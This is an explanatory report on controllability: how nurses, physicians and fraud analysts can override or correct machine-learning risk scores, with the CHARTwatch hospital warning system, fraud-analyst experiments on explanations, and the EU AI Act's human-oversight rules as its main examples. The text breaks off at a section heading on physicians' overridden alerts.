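# Letting domain experts correct machine-learning outputs in healthcare and fraud detection: what controllability means and what has been measured

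## Machine-learning tools in clinics and fraud departments, and the experts who use them

Hospitals use machine-learning models to identify patients who may soon get worse. Banks, insurers and online shops use them to identify payments and claims that may be fraudulent. In many of these settings, a nurse, physician or fraud analyst then reviews the case and decides what to do. These domain experts are trained in the subject of the decision but usually not in machine learning. They sometimes have good reason to think the tool is wrong. Controllability is the degree to which they can then change its output, its explanation or its later behaviour as they intend. What they can change depends on how the tool produces an output and where that output goes next.

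### From a case to an alert

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable settings, which a computer tunes on past cases in a process called training. Developers describe each case by its features, which are recorded facts such as the amount of a payment or a patient's heart rate. They also attach a label, which records the outcome, such as whether the payment was fraudulent or whether the patient died or recovered. Once the formula reproduces the labels well enough, it can take the features of a new case and return an output. In clinics and fraud departments, that output is often a score that rises with the risk.

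CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, is a well-documented example. In *From compute to care*, Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it from the age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs of patients admitted between 2011 and 2019. The developers divided each hospital stay into six-hour windows, averaged repeated measurements in each window, and added features for whether anyone had taken a measurement and how long ago. One formula scores each window. A second calculates the final risk from the current score, the patient's starting score and the change since then.

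A score needs a threshold before anyone acts on it, even when no machine learning is involved. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* explains that the British National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which staff can add up by hand from vital signs, runs from 0 to 20, and that a score of 7 or more requires urgent review by a senior clinician. A machine-learning model's threshold works the same way, and only cases above it raise an alert.

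Suppose a bank's model scores 100,000 transactions, of which 200 are fraudulent (the numbers are invented). It raises 1,000 alerts, and 140 of those are for real frauds.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 140 true positives | 860 false positives | 1,000 |
| No alert | 60 false negatives | 98,940 true negatives | 99,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 140 / 1,000 = 14%. Recall is the share of frauds that raise an alert, here 140 / 200 = 70%. Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, is 99.08% in this example. A model that never raised an alert would have a higher accuracy, 99.8%, even though it would find no fraud.

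Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the bank lowered it until the model raised 3,000 alerts and caught 170 frauds (again invented), recall would rise to 85% and precision would fall below 6%. Precision also depends on how rare fraud is. If there were 100 frauds instead of 200, the precision of the same model, with the same error rates, would drop from 14% to about 7.5%.

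The invented figures are close to real ones. In *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (2021), Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues built a system for cheque deposits at a French bank, where about 0.1% of deposits were fraudulent. On their test data it reached a precision of 5.6% and a recall of 77.8%, so the bank's staff would open about 18 alerts for each fraud they found. Hospital models do somewhat better. A systematic review by Linnen and colleagues, cited in *MultiCardioNet*, found 4.9 alerts for each true deterioration with statistical and machine-learning models and 7.1 with traditional point scores.

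The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on staffing. The French bank's anti-fraud department could handle at most 30 alerts a day. In Toronto, clinicians told the developers they would accept two false alerts for each true one, and the developers chose a threshold that gave a precision of 40% on past data. In use, precision was 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. Prompt treatment may have saved some patients whose alerts were then counted as false, but this can't fully explain the drop, because precision had already fallen to 31% during a silent trial in which clinicians received no alerts.

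### One alert in a fraud department

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of an analyst's work. It studies card payments at a large online merchant, whose model scores every transaction from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the transactions with scores in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules pick out.

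The analyst opens the transaction and sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet address, the type of browser and device, and the history of the card or account. They can approve, reject or escalate the transaction. If they escalate it, a senior analyst researches it further or asks the customer whether the purchase is theirs.

In the experiment, analysts averaged 79 seconds per case without the model's score and 51 seconds with it, counting an extra ten minutes for each escalated case. By that count, most of the time saved came from escalating fewer cases, as the escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. At 51 seconds each, the 1,000 alerts in the invented example would take about 14 hours to review. Other departments may be much slower. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes a median of six minutes per case, which would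 bring the total to 100 hours, but according to its documentation no public source supports the six-minute figure.

At first review, the analyst may have little information that the model lacks. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their model picks up the same signals in the data as the analysts do, which would explain why the score made the analysts faster without significantly reducing the merchant's losses. The clearest extra information comes from the telephone call, but few cases get that far. Analysts can also draw on their experience of new schemes, which a model trained on old frauds has no examples of.

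Insurance claims are handled more slowly and by more people. *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims* (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in the Netherlands. A claim handler reviews a claim, asks the customer questions if something seems off, and passes a suspicious case to a fraud investigator. The investigator decides independently whether the claim is fraudulent and must collect legal evidence either way. One insurer calls its tool a "fraud risk model" to make clear that the investigator, not the software, detects fraud. Investigators are responsible for deciding cases, while senior managers approve the model and are accountable for it. This account is based on five interviews, all with managers and specialists and none with claim handlers.

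### One risk score on a hospital ward

Every hour, CHARTwatch sorts about 84 patients in general internal medicine into high, medium and low risk. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the system pages the charge nurse, who runs the shift, and the medical team's phone, usually carried by a resident (a physician in specialist training). The message includes the patient's name and record number, a statement that the patient "is high risk for transfer to ICU or death", and a link to the hospital's protocol, but no reason for the score.

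The team then has hours to act, while the fraud analyst had about a minute. Abnormal vital signs are often present around 24 hours before a patient dies or goes to intensive care, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. The protocol calls for vital signs every four hours over the next day, which a physician must order and a nurse must take. Staff followed this for 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. Staff who are never paged also receive the risk groups. Charge nurses get the full list by email twice a day and try to assign high-risk patients to more experienced nurses, and the palliative care team gets a daily list of patients newly at high risk.

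Clinicians on a ward have much information that never enters the formula, such as whether a patient looks grey or has become confused, and what the patient wants. An early version of CHARTwatch did use nurses' notes and medication records, but the developers removed both because the database connections were unreliable. They report that performance did not suffer. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that clinicians often recognise subtle signs before early warning scores reflect them, because staff record the underlying data late or inconsistently.

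An expert who disagrees with a machine-learning score will sometimes be wrong. *P-WIN deployment* followed 1,005 patients in a children's intensive care unit from January to April 2026. The machine-learning alert identified 73% of critical events between one and 24 hours ahead, while the clinicians' regular huddle, a short team meeting about who is at risk, identified 23%. The gap probably overstates what clinicians missed, because the huddle is only one of the ways they notice trouble.

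St. Michael's advised clinicians to combine CHARTWatch's predictions with their own judgement, so clinicians still make the treatment decisions. A committee of physicians, nurses and the lead data scientist oversees the tool. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in unanticipated deaths. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the evaluation compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions, before and after the launch, with 8,470 admissions to units that had no alerts. The evaluation did not randomize patients, and it measured the combined effect of the alerts, training and protocol, so how much the score alone contributed is unknown.

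### Where the two domains differ

Merchants can estimate the cost of each kind of error in money. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value, because the merchant loses the goods, the card company charges a fee, and lax checks attract more fraud. They counted a blocked legitimate purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value, because the customer may pay another way or may leave for good. On a $100 order, the losses would be $300 and $80. Insurers weigh errors differently because a false positive can mean accusing an honest customer of a crime. The head of anti-fraud at one Dutch insurer said he would rather miss some fraud than use less ethical or less explainable methods to find it. On a hospital ward, a missed case can mean that a patient dies. False alerts take up staff time, and too many cause alert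 fatigue, in which staff stop responding. To limit this, CHARTwatch sends no further alerts about a patient for 48 hours after each one.

The volumes also differ greatly. The cheque project started from more than 16 million cheques in a single year, and the merchant's data covered 231,362 transactions over eight weeks. CHARTwatch sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day, few enough for a clinician to go to the bedside for each one. Fraud departments cannot review most of their transactions, so the threshold determines which cases an expert judges.

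Fraud teams also face opponents who imitate good customers, probe for weak points and change their methods once a barrier works. Only three people at the French bank knew the exact alert rules, for fear of leaks. Insurers limit what they tell customers about a suspicious claim for the same reason, since a detailed explanation could show someone how to commit the next fraud. Hospital data also shift, though not because illness adapts to avoid detection. During CHARTwatch's silent trial, the laboratory changed its test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the ward was then reorganised because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

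Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient died or went to intensive care, although treatment may have changed the outcome. Fraud departments can learn of a fraud much later, when the card's owner disputes the charge, or never.

### What an explanation usually looks like

Some tools show the score with an explanation, in terms people understand, of how the model reached it. The most common form is a short list of the features that affected the score most. Analysts at the online merchant saw six features, each in red if it pushed the score towards fraud or in green if it pushed the score away. For an invented transaction with a score of 590, the list might show a new shipping address and a foreign internet connection in red, and a five-year-old account in green.

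Software computes such lists after the fact. LIME, one popular method, makes small changes to the case, watches how the score moves, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, another, divides the difference between this score and the average score among the features, so that the shares add up:

$$\text{score} = \text{average score} + \text{share}_1 + \text{share}_2 + \dots + \text{share}_n$$

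The shares describe the model's arithmetic. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an attribution identifies a contribution to an output, which doesn't by itself establish a cause or a treatment that would work. A low blood pressure at the top of a patient's list doesn't mean that raising the pressure will save the patient. Van den Berg and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that the lists for false alerts look very similar to the lists for true ones, because the model scored both as suspicious. The lists therefore give little help to an investigator trying to find the 860 false alerts among 1,000.

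One Dutch insurer translates the model's list of factors into three to five lines of plain language, such as a note that the address appears in another claim. Another leaves the factors out of the file it gives investigators, so that they don't look only for what the model has marked.

### Three grades of evaluation

Researchers use tests at three levels of realism to find out whether any of this helps the expert. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the scheme, and *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) applies it to fraud.

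A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. Researchers compute a property of the explanation, such as how closely it matches the model's behaviour, or simulate the user with software, as *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) did with fraud analysts. These evaluations cost little, but they don't show what a real analyst would do.

In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay people recruited online, perform a simplified task. A common one is to guess the model's output from the explanation. Fraud analysts never have to do that, and Amarasinghe and colleagues cite experiments in which success at guessing did not predict success at the real decision.

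An application-grounded study tests a tool with its intended users, doing their real task on real data. Such studies are rare, and their results can still mislead. Jesus and colleagues had three professional analysts judge transactions, half of which were fraudulent. The analysts were most accurate with the transaction data alone. Seeing the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and they regained some accuracy when they also saw explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a new study with the same merchant and analysts, but restored the true fraud rate of 15% in the review band, allowed escalation, and measured dollars as well as errors. This time the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. Explanations brought no measurable further improvement and slowed the analysts down, and lists of randomly chosen features did about as well as the genuine explanations.

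The second study deserves more weight because its conditions are closer to those of the analysts' actual work. But it had only three participants, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of their gain in speed. In both experiments, the analysts could disagree with the model but could not change it.

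## What controllability means

Suppose an analyst at the online merchant approves a purchase that the model scored at 590, and the merchant ships the goods. The approval doesn't change the score or the red and green factors on the screen, and a similar purchase tomorrow will score about 590 again. The analyst has controlled the decision, but it isn't obvious that they have controlled the tool. Researchers who write about controllability disagree about what the user should control.

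### Three definitions

The narrowest definition concerns the explanation alone. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (whether it is faithful to the model), compactness and controllability. It defines controllability as the extent to which a user can control, correct or interact with an explanation, and sums this up as "Can the user influence the explanation?" Its examples include conversational explanations and methods that let the user correct an explanation. An analyst who could ask what the score would be without the foreign internet connection would have some controllability in this sense, even if the score itself never changed.

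*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed studies that tested explanations on users and listed 30 properties that researchers had measured. One of them, control over the system, is whether an explanation makes users perceive the system as controllable. The review groups it with other properties about what an explanation adds to the experience of working with the system. It also compares the 30 properties with the twelve and finds no counterpart among the twelve for control over the system. Controllability of the explanation is one of the twelve but has no counterpart among the 30, as none of the reviewed studies had measured whether users could control an explanation. Some researchers had made explanations interactive for only one group of users, but they did so to study the effect on other outcomes.

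In *How to explain AI systems to end users*, Laato, Tiainen and colleagues found five goals that researchers pursue when they explain AI systems to users: understandability, trustworthiness, transparency, controllability and fairness. They define controllability as "End users' subjective sense of control over the AI system", and draw on three studies for this goal. The first, tested with medical professionals, proposed that people want explanations partly to predict and control what a system does. The second, on online recommendations, found that users feel more in control when explanations help them understand how the system really works. In the third, people who drew pictures with an AI program wanted to give it commands and to choose when it gave explanations.

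These definitions describe different things. Nauta and colleagues mean something the user can do to an explanation. Kim and her co-authors mean an explanation's effect on the user's view of the system. Laato and colleagues mean a feeling about the system that explanations should strengthen. The last two are forms of perceived control, which is how much control users say they have, whatever effect their actions have. None of the three definitions covers whether users can change a wrong score or stop the model from making the same mistake again, which a fraud analyst or physician would probably ask about first.

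### Is it a property of the explanation at all?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, object even to the narrow definition. They left controllability out of VXAI, their framework for evaluating explanations without human participants, for two reasons. They distinguish the process that produces an explanation from the resulting information, which they call the explanans. Whether a user can interact with the explanans, they argue, depends on how the software presents it and not necessarily on the explanans itself. They add that Nauta and colleagues offer no way to measure controllability except through user interaction, which VXAI avoids.

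The first reason holds for interactive features that change only how an explanation is presented, such as a button on the merchant's screen that unfolds three more factors below the three already shown. It fails when the user's feedback goes back into the process and changes the content of the next explanation. Nauta and colleagues found two papers that measured this kind of change. Both recorded how accurate the written explanations were after rounds of user feedback.

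The second reason is partly wrong. One of those two papers also calculated how often an explanation mentioned the concepts a user cared about and left out the ones the user didn't. Nauta and colleagues point out that researchers can calculate this ratio from an existing record of users' interests, with no user present. Still, Dembinsky and colleagues are right that nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether it is controllable. A user may be able to correct the same six factors in one interface but not in another. Controllability depends on both the tool and the user, since one user may have more permissions than another.

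Correcting an explanation is useful to the expert only if the correction also changes the model. Nauta and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks wrong to a person but describes the classifier correctly. If a user could remove the snow from the explanation, the explanation would look better but be false, because the classifier would still rely on snow. The same would happen if an analyst deleted the foreign connection from the list of factors without changing its weight in the model.

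### A working definition

A definition of controllability for clinics and fraud departments therefore has to include more than explanations and feelings. This report defines it as the degree to which a user can change a tool's output, explanation or later behaviour as intended. To describe any particular power that an expert has, it is enough to state what it changes, how long the change lasts, and whether the change is the one the expert intended.

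The invented examples in the table answer the first two questions. The last column gives the nearest form of user agency in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on decisions people make with AI assistance.

| What changes | Example | How long it usually lasts | Form of user agency in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | An analyst approves a purchase that scored 590 | This case | Outcome control |
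| Output | A physician moves a patient from high to low risk, and every list updates | This case | Outcome control |
| Explanation | An analyst asks for the score without one factor | While the case is open | Interactive explanations |
| Data | A nurse corrects a mistyped heart rate, and the model scores the patient again | This case, or later ones if the data go into training | Direction on input data |
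| Model | Analysts' feedback lowers the weight of foreign connections | Later cases | Feedback or personalization |

The difference between a decision and an output is easy to miss when the same person makes the decision and receives the output. A resident at St. Michael's can decide that a patient in CHARTwatch's high-risk group needs nothing more, but the patient still appears on the charge nurse's and palliative care team's lists. The resident would need control of the output to change what those colleagues see.

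An expert overrides a model by deciding a case against its output without changing the model. A correction, such as a new label for an old case, is expert input meant to change the model or its later outputs. Steering is a kind of correction in which the expert uses an interface to adjust the training data, the features, parts of the model or its settings.

Lai and colleagues also list the level of machine agency, which is how much of the task the machine does by itself. It doesn't fit in any single row because it determines which decisions reach the expert. Their survey leaves out studies meant to improve the model, so it is more useful on changes to a single case than on lasting ones. Agency in their sense also doesn't always involve control of a tool. Some experimenters withheld the model's predictions altogether to leave the human as much agency as possible, but this would give a physician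 no more control over the model.

The third question, about intention, separates control from influence. Clinicians helped set CHARTwatch's alert threshold by telling the developers how many false alerts they would accept. This influenced every later alert, but the clinicians got more false alerts in use than they had said they would accept, so the result was only roughly what they had intended. They also had to go through the developers, and nothing suggests that a clinician on the ward could change the threshold afterwards.

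### Hard cases

An override button that changes a decision but not the model gives the expert full control of that one decision. This is useful, because the decision is what matters to the patient or customer, but it doesn't make the tool controllable. If the model makes the same error on 50 similar purchases (an invented number), the analyst has to catch it each time.

The reverse case is a slider that has no effect. Suppose a screen lets physicians set how much weight the model should give to age, but the software ignores the setting. Physicians may well feel more in control, and the tool would then be more controllable by the definition of Laato and colleagues. It would not be more controllable by the working definition, because the setting doesn't change the output. Experiments on perceived control have examined whether people notice the difference. A slider that works but that nobody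 understands is little better, because physicians can't predict which way the output will move and can get the result they intended only by luck.

Experts can also change a model without meaning to. If the merchant later trains a new model on its analysts' decisions, an approval meant to settle one purchase becomes a label that affects the scores of thousands of others. The analyst may have approved the purchase because the customer explained it over the phone. The label then trains the model to treat similar purchases as legitimate, even though the features don't include the call.

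A correction that fixes one case and breaks ten is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on what the expert intended. Suppose an analyst marks a purchase as legitimate, the model updates, and ten unrelated frauds now score below the fraud threshold. The analyst wanted to fix one error and leave everything else unchanged, so the tool's controllability is low. Suppose instead that the analyst wrote a rule to approve all purchases from customers with five-year-old accounts. The model follows the rule exactly, and ten frauds from stolen old accounts get through. The analyst had complete control but wrote a bad rule. The working definition distinguishes these two failures, which need different remedies. The developers should repair the first tool, but the second needs a check on the corrections experts can make.

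Finally, a system may choose which cases the expert sees. The merchant's system chooses by score, and analysts review almost only the middle band. An analyst can override the model on every case they see but still has no say over roughly five transactions in six. Any claim about how much control experts have should therefore state whether it covers all cases or only those that reach them. An analyst who could change the limits of the band would have much more control, because they could decide whether the model or an analyst judges each later transaction.

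### Interpretability and contestability

Controllability is the extent to which users can change what a model does. It differs from interpretability, the extent to which they can understand the model, and a tool can have either without the other. The British warning score NEWS2 is highly interpretable, since staff can add it up by hand, but a nurse who thinks it gives too little weight to a symptom can't change the points. Users may still be able to change a model that nobody can interpret by giving it new labels for its next training. Interpretability still helps with control, because an expert who can see why a score is high has a better idea of what to correct.

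Contestability is the ability of the person affected by a decision, such as a patient, cardholder or insurance claimant, to challenge it and have someone reconsider it. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain significant decisions that an organisation makes by purely automated means. They do not need access to the model to do this, and a successful challenge may reverse the decision without changing the model.

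Some of the literature doesn't separate the people who use a system from the people affected by its decisions. Laato and colleagues count both as end users, so a "sense of control" could belong to either. Kim and colleagues restrict the term to those who work with the outputs directly when making a decision. The narrower usage is better here because the two groups' interests can conflict. When a Dutch insurer tells a suspected customer little about the case, it makes the decision harder to contest without reducing the investigator's control. But contestability does depend on the expert's powers in one respect, because a complaint is pointless if the employee who receives it can't depart from the model's output.

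### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these powers a legal requirement. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. To control the system directly, they must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

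Disregarding or overriding an output changes the decision in one case. The stop button affects every case, but only by ending the system's operation. Neither lets the overseer correct the model, so a hospital tool could have a working override and stop button and still repeat the same error on every similar patient. Oversight is also broader than controllability, since it includes monitoring a system and knowing its limits, which don't change the system.

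The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it affects clinics and fraud departments differently. Under the 2024 text, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device, as it usually does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients and scoring people's creditworthiness. The creditworthiness entry explicitly excepts systems that detect financial fraud. A payment model like the merchant's or the French bank's is therefore not high-risk under that entry, and Article 14 doesn't oblige anyone to give its analysts an override. The exception doesn't apply to a separate entry on systems that authorities use to decide whether to grant or withdraw public benefits.

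None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law had taken effect.

Other parts of the Act may make lasting corrections harder. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. Physicians can therefore override a certified tool as often as they like, but a hospital that wanted to retrain it on their corrections would have to arrange this with the provider beforehand. One reason for this caution is that a model that learns in use can change its outputs for patients nobody had in mind when making the correction.

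### Why high-stakes tools ought to be controllable

The usual case for controllability is an argument from better outcomes. It has four premises, and later sections test each of them.

| Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|
| Models make errors | "Overriding a single output" |
| Experts can spot some of these errors | "Overriding a single output" |
| Experts can express the fix in a form the tool accepts | "Correcting the model through labels and explanations" and "Changing the training data, the model or the output directly" |
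| The fix improves outcomes | "When an expert's correction is wrong or misleading" |

Not every false alert is a model error that someone should correct. If the score behind an alert at the French bank means "about a one in 18 chance of fraud", then about 17 of every 18 customers flagged with that score should be honest, and their scores were correct. An expert who clears those 17 has done useful work without finding anything wrong with the model. The case for expert correction depends on errors of another kind, such as a score that is too high because a feature is out of date or because the model has never seen a new type of fraud.

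That experts can spot some errors is also not enough by itself, because they will sometimes override an output that was right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *p* the share of wrong outputs that the expert overrides, and *q* the share of right outputs that the expert overrides. If outputs are simply yes or no and all errors cost the same, overriding reduces the number of errors only when

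$$p \times e > q \times (1 - e)$$

In an invented example, a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. An expert who overrides 60 of the wrong outputs and 5% of the 900 right ones removes 60 errors and adds 45, leaving 15 fewer errors overall. If the expert instead overrides 10% of the right outputs, they add 90 errors, leaving 30 more overall. For overrides to reduce errors when a model is wrong 10% of the time, the share of wrong outputs the expert overrides (*p*) has to be more than nine times the share of right outputs they override (*q*). The more accurate the model is, the more selective the expert has to be.

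An expert can be useful without being better than the model overall. In the children's intensive care unit described earlier, the clinicians' huddle identified far fewer critical events than the alert did, but the huddle could still be valuable if it caught many that the alert missed. The two detection rates don't measure how many events only the huddle caught.

Expressing the fix may be the least examined of the four premises. An expert who overrides the model only has to decide the case, but one who corrects it has to put the correction in terms the tool can use. Kim and colleagues describe interviews in which people who worked with a fraud model said that a list of separate factors didn't meet their needs, because fraud lies in how the factors combine into a plausible scenario. An investigator who thinks in scenarios may have no way to state an objection in a tool that accepts only changes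 to single factors. Similarly, a physician worried because a patient looks grey can label the score as too low, but the model has no feature for how the patient looks, so it may link the label to something else.

Even a good fix may not improve outcomes. Kim and colleagues note that explanations can make a system seem more understandable and trustworthy without affecting how well users do the task, and the same could be true of controls. More accurate decisions don't guarantee better results either. When Amarasinghe and colleagues showed the merchant's analysts the model's score, the analysts' accuracy rose but the merchant's losses didn't fall significantly.

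One reason to give experts control applies whether or not it improves outcomes. Dutch fraud investigators are responsible for the cases they decide, and it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for decisions they can't change. This supports a right to override the model's output, but it doesn't by itself support a right to retrain the model, for which senior managers are accountable.

The other consideration is who should have control. An override affects one case, whereas a correction affects every colleague who uses the tool, so a careless or dishonest employee could do a lot of damage by making corrections. If every analyst at the French bank could rewrite its alert rules, the bank would also have to tell all of them what it had told only three people. A fraud department might therefore reasonably let all its analysts override the model but only a few correct it.

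## Overriding a single output

A fraud department that lets all its analysts override the model will want to know how often they do so and whether they are right. How much it can find out depends partly on what the software records, because an expert can depart from an output in several ways, some of which leave almost no trace.

### What an override leaves behind

The easiest override is to ignore an alert. If a resident reads a CHARTwatch page and does nothing, the hospital can infer this only from missing records, such as the extra vital-sign checks the protocol requires. Prescribing software keeps a fuller record. When a physician orders a drug that conflicts with an allergy or another drug on file, an alert interrupts the order. The physician then changes the order or overrides the alert, usually giving a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*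 (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons physicians gave in 23 studies, including "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before". Some systems also accepted "other" with no explanation, so the reason for those overrides was not recorded.

An expert can also replace the model's class or score. When an analyst at the online merchant approves a high-scoring transaction, a log can record both the score and the decision, but a reader can't tell from those two entries why they differ.

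Physicians can also override a language model's output by editing it, for example when the model drafts a discharge letter. If the software stores both the draft and the signed version, every change is preserved, but someone has to read the changes to tell a corrected dose from a punctuation change. If it stores only the signed version, nobody can later tell whether the physician rewrote the letter or accepted it unread.

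Finally, an expert can ask a senior analyst for a second review. The record then shows that the first analyst was unsure and what the senior analyst decided, but not what the first analyst would have decided alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed in their experiment that the senior analyst is always correct, which makes escalation look as accurate as possible.

### When overriding raises accuracy

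The earlier inequality shows whether overriding reduces errors, and the same terms give the size of the change. Let *e* again be the model's error rate, and let *c* and *f* (earlier *p* and *q*) be the shares of wrong and right outputs that the expert overrides. With only two classes, such as fraud and no fraud, every override turns a wrong output right or a right one wrong, so the expert adds *e* × *c* to the model's accuracy and removes (1 − *e*) × *f*:

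$$\text{change in accuracy} = e \cdot c - (1 - e) \cdot f$$

Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases and the expert corrects half of the errors. If the expert also overrides 5% of the right outputs, accuracy rises by 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. If the expert overrides 6% of them, which is nine more needless overrides per 1,000 cases, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. The expert breaks even by overriding about 5.6% of the right outputs. That figure would drop to 2.6% if the model's error rate halved and the expert still corrected half of the errors.

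Diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, so a physician can replace a wrong output with another wrong answer. Here, *c* should count only the overrides that end in the right answer.

Accuracy also treats all errors alike. By the merchant's estimates, approving a $100 fraud costs $300 and blocking a $100 legitimate order costs $80. The saving in dollars from a set of overrides is then

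$$300 \times (\text{frauds stopped} - \text{frauds released}) + 80 \times (\text{good orders released} - \text{good orders blocked})$$

Suppose the expert with the 0.4-point loss reviewed 1,000 orders of $100 each (the numbers are again invented). The expert corrected 50 errors by stopping 20 frauds and releasing 30 good orders, but made 54 new errors by releasing 4 frauds and blocking 50 good orders. Accuracy fell, but the merchant saved $3,200, because each released fraud costs an estimated $300 and each blocked good order $80. If 20 of the 54 new errors had been released frauds, the merchant would have lost $320. By the same estimates, an analyst should block an order whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 80/380, or about 21%, even though most orders near that level are legitimate.

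### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues expected explanations to help analysts decide when to confirm or override the merchant's model. With only three analysts available, they randomly assigned transactions rather than analysts to seven conditions, with 500 transactions in each. The analysts first saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then five versions of the screen that also included a list of features.

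Three of those versions used real explanation methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a form of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. The other two were placebos, one listing random features and the other irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

The main measure was the share of potential revenue that the merchant lost to wrong decisions. This is the total loss from approved frauds and blocked orders, estimated as above, divided by four times the value of all legitimate orders. The researchers multiplied by four because they assumed that a customer's future business is worth three times the current order.

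| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
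| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The analysts approved 81% of transactions with the score and 72% without it, so they blocked fewer legitimate orders. But they still missed about half the frauds, which cost more than blocked legitimate orders, so lost revenue did not fall significantly.

None of the real explanations significantly changed lost revenue, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone, but they made the analysts more confident. Analysts were sure of their decisions in 12% of cases with the data alone and 24% with the score, and explanations raised that share by more than ten percentage points over the score alone. With placebo explanations, their confidence fell to about its level with the score alone, but their decisions were no worse.

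These null results are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the apparent fall in frauds caught, from 49% to about 39%, amounts to seven or eight transactions. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore the lists by then. Because a score in the review band isn't a yes-or-no verdict, the experiment provides no values for *c* and *f*.

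The contradiction with the earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues probably arises because that experiment used an artificial fraud rate of 50%, had no escalation option and measured accuracy instead of money. At the true fraud rate of 15%, approving every transaction would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition. But if frauds and legitimate orders have the same average value, it would cost about 13% of revenue, a larger loss than in any condition.

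The fraud rate may also explain why the score itself seemed harmful in the earlier experiment. In the later experiment, the score led analysts to approve more transactions, which raised accuracy because most transactions were legitimate. The same shift would lower accuracy if half the transactions were fraudulent.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features matched past decisions, and they wanted a screen that directed them to the relevant data. None of the methods offered either. They also missed the feedback on their decisions that they get at work.

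Experiments in other fields found similarly small benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who saw explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the model's prediction. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, so this is separate evidence.

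### The alerts that physicians override

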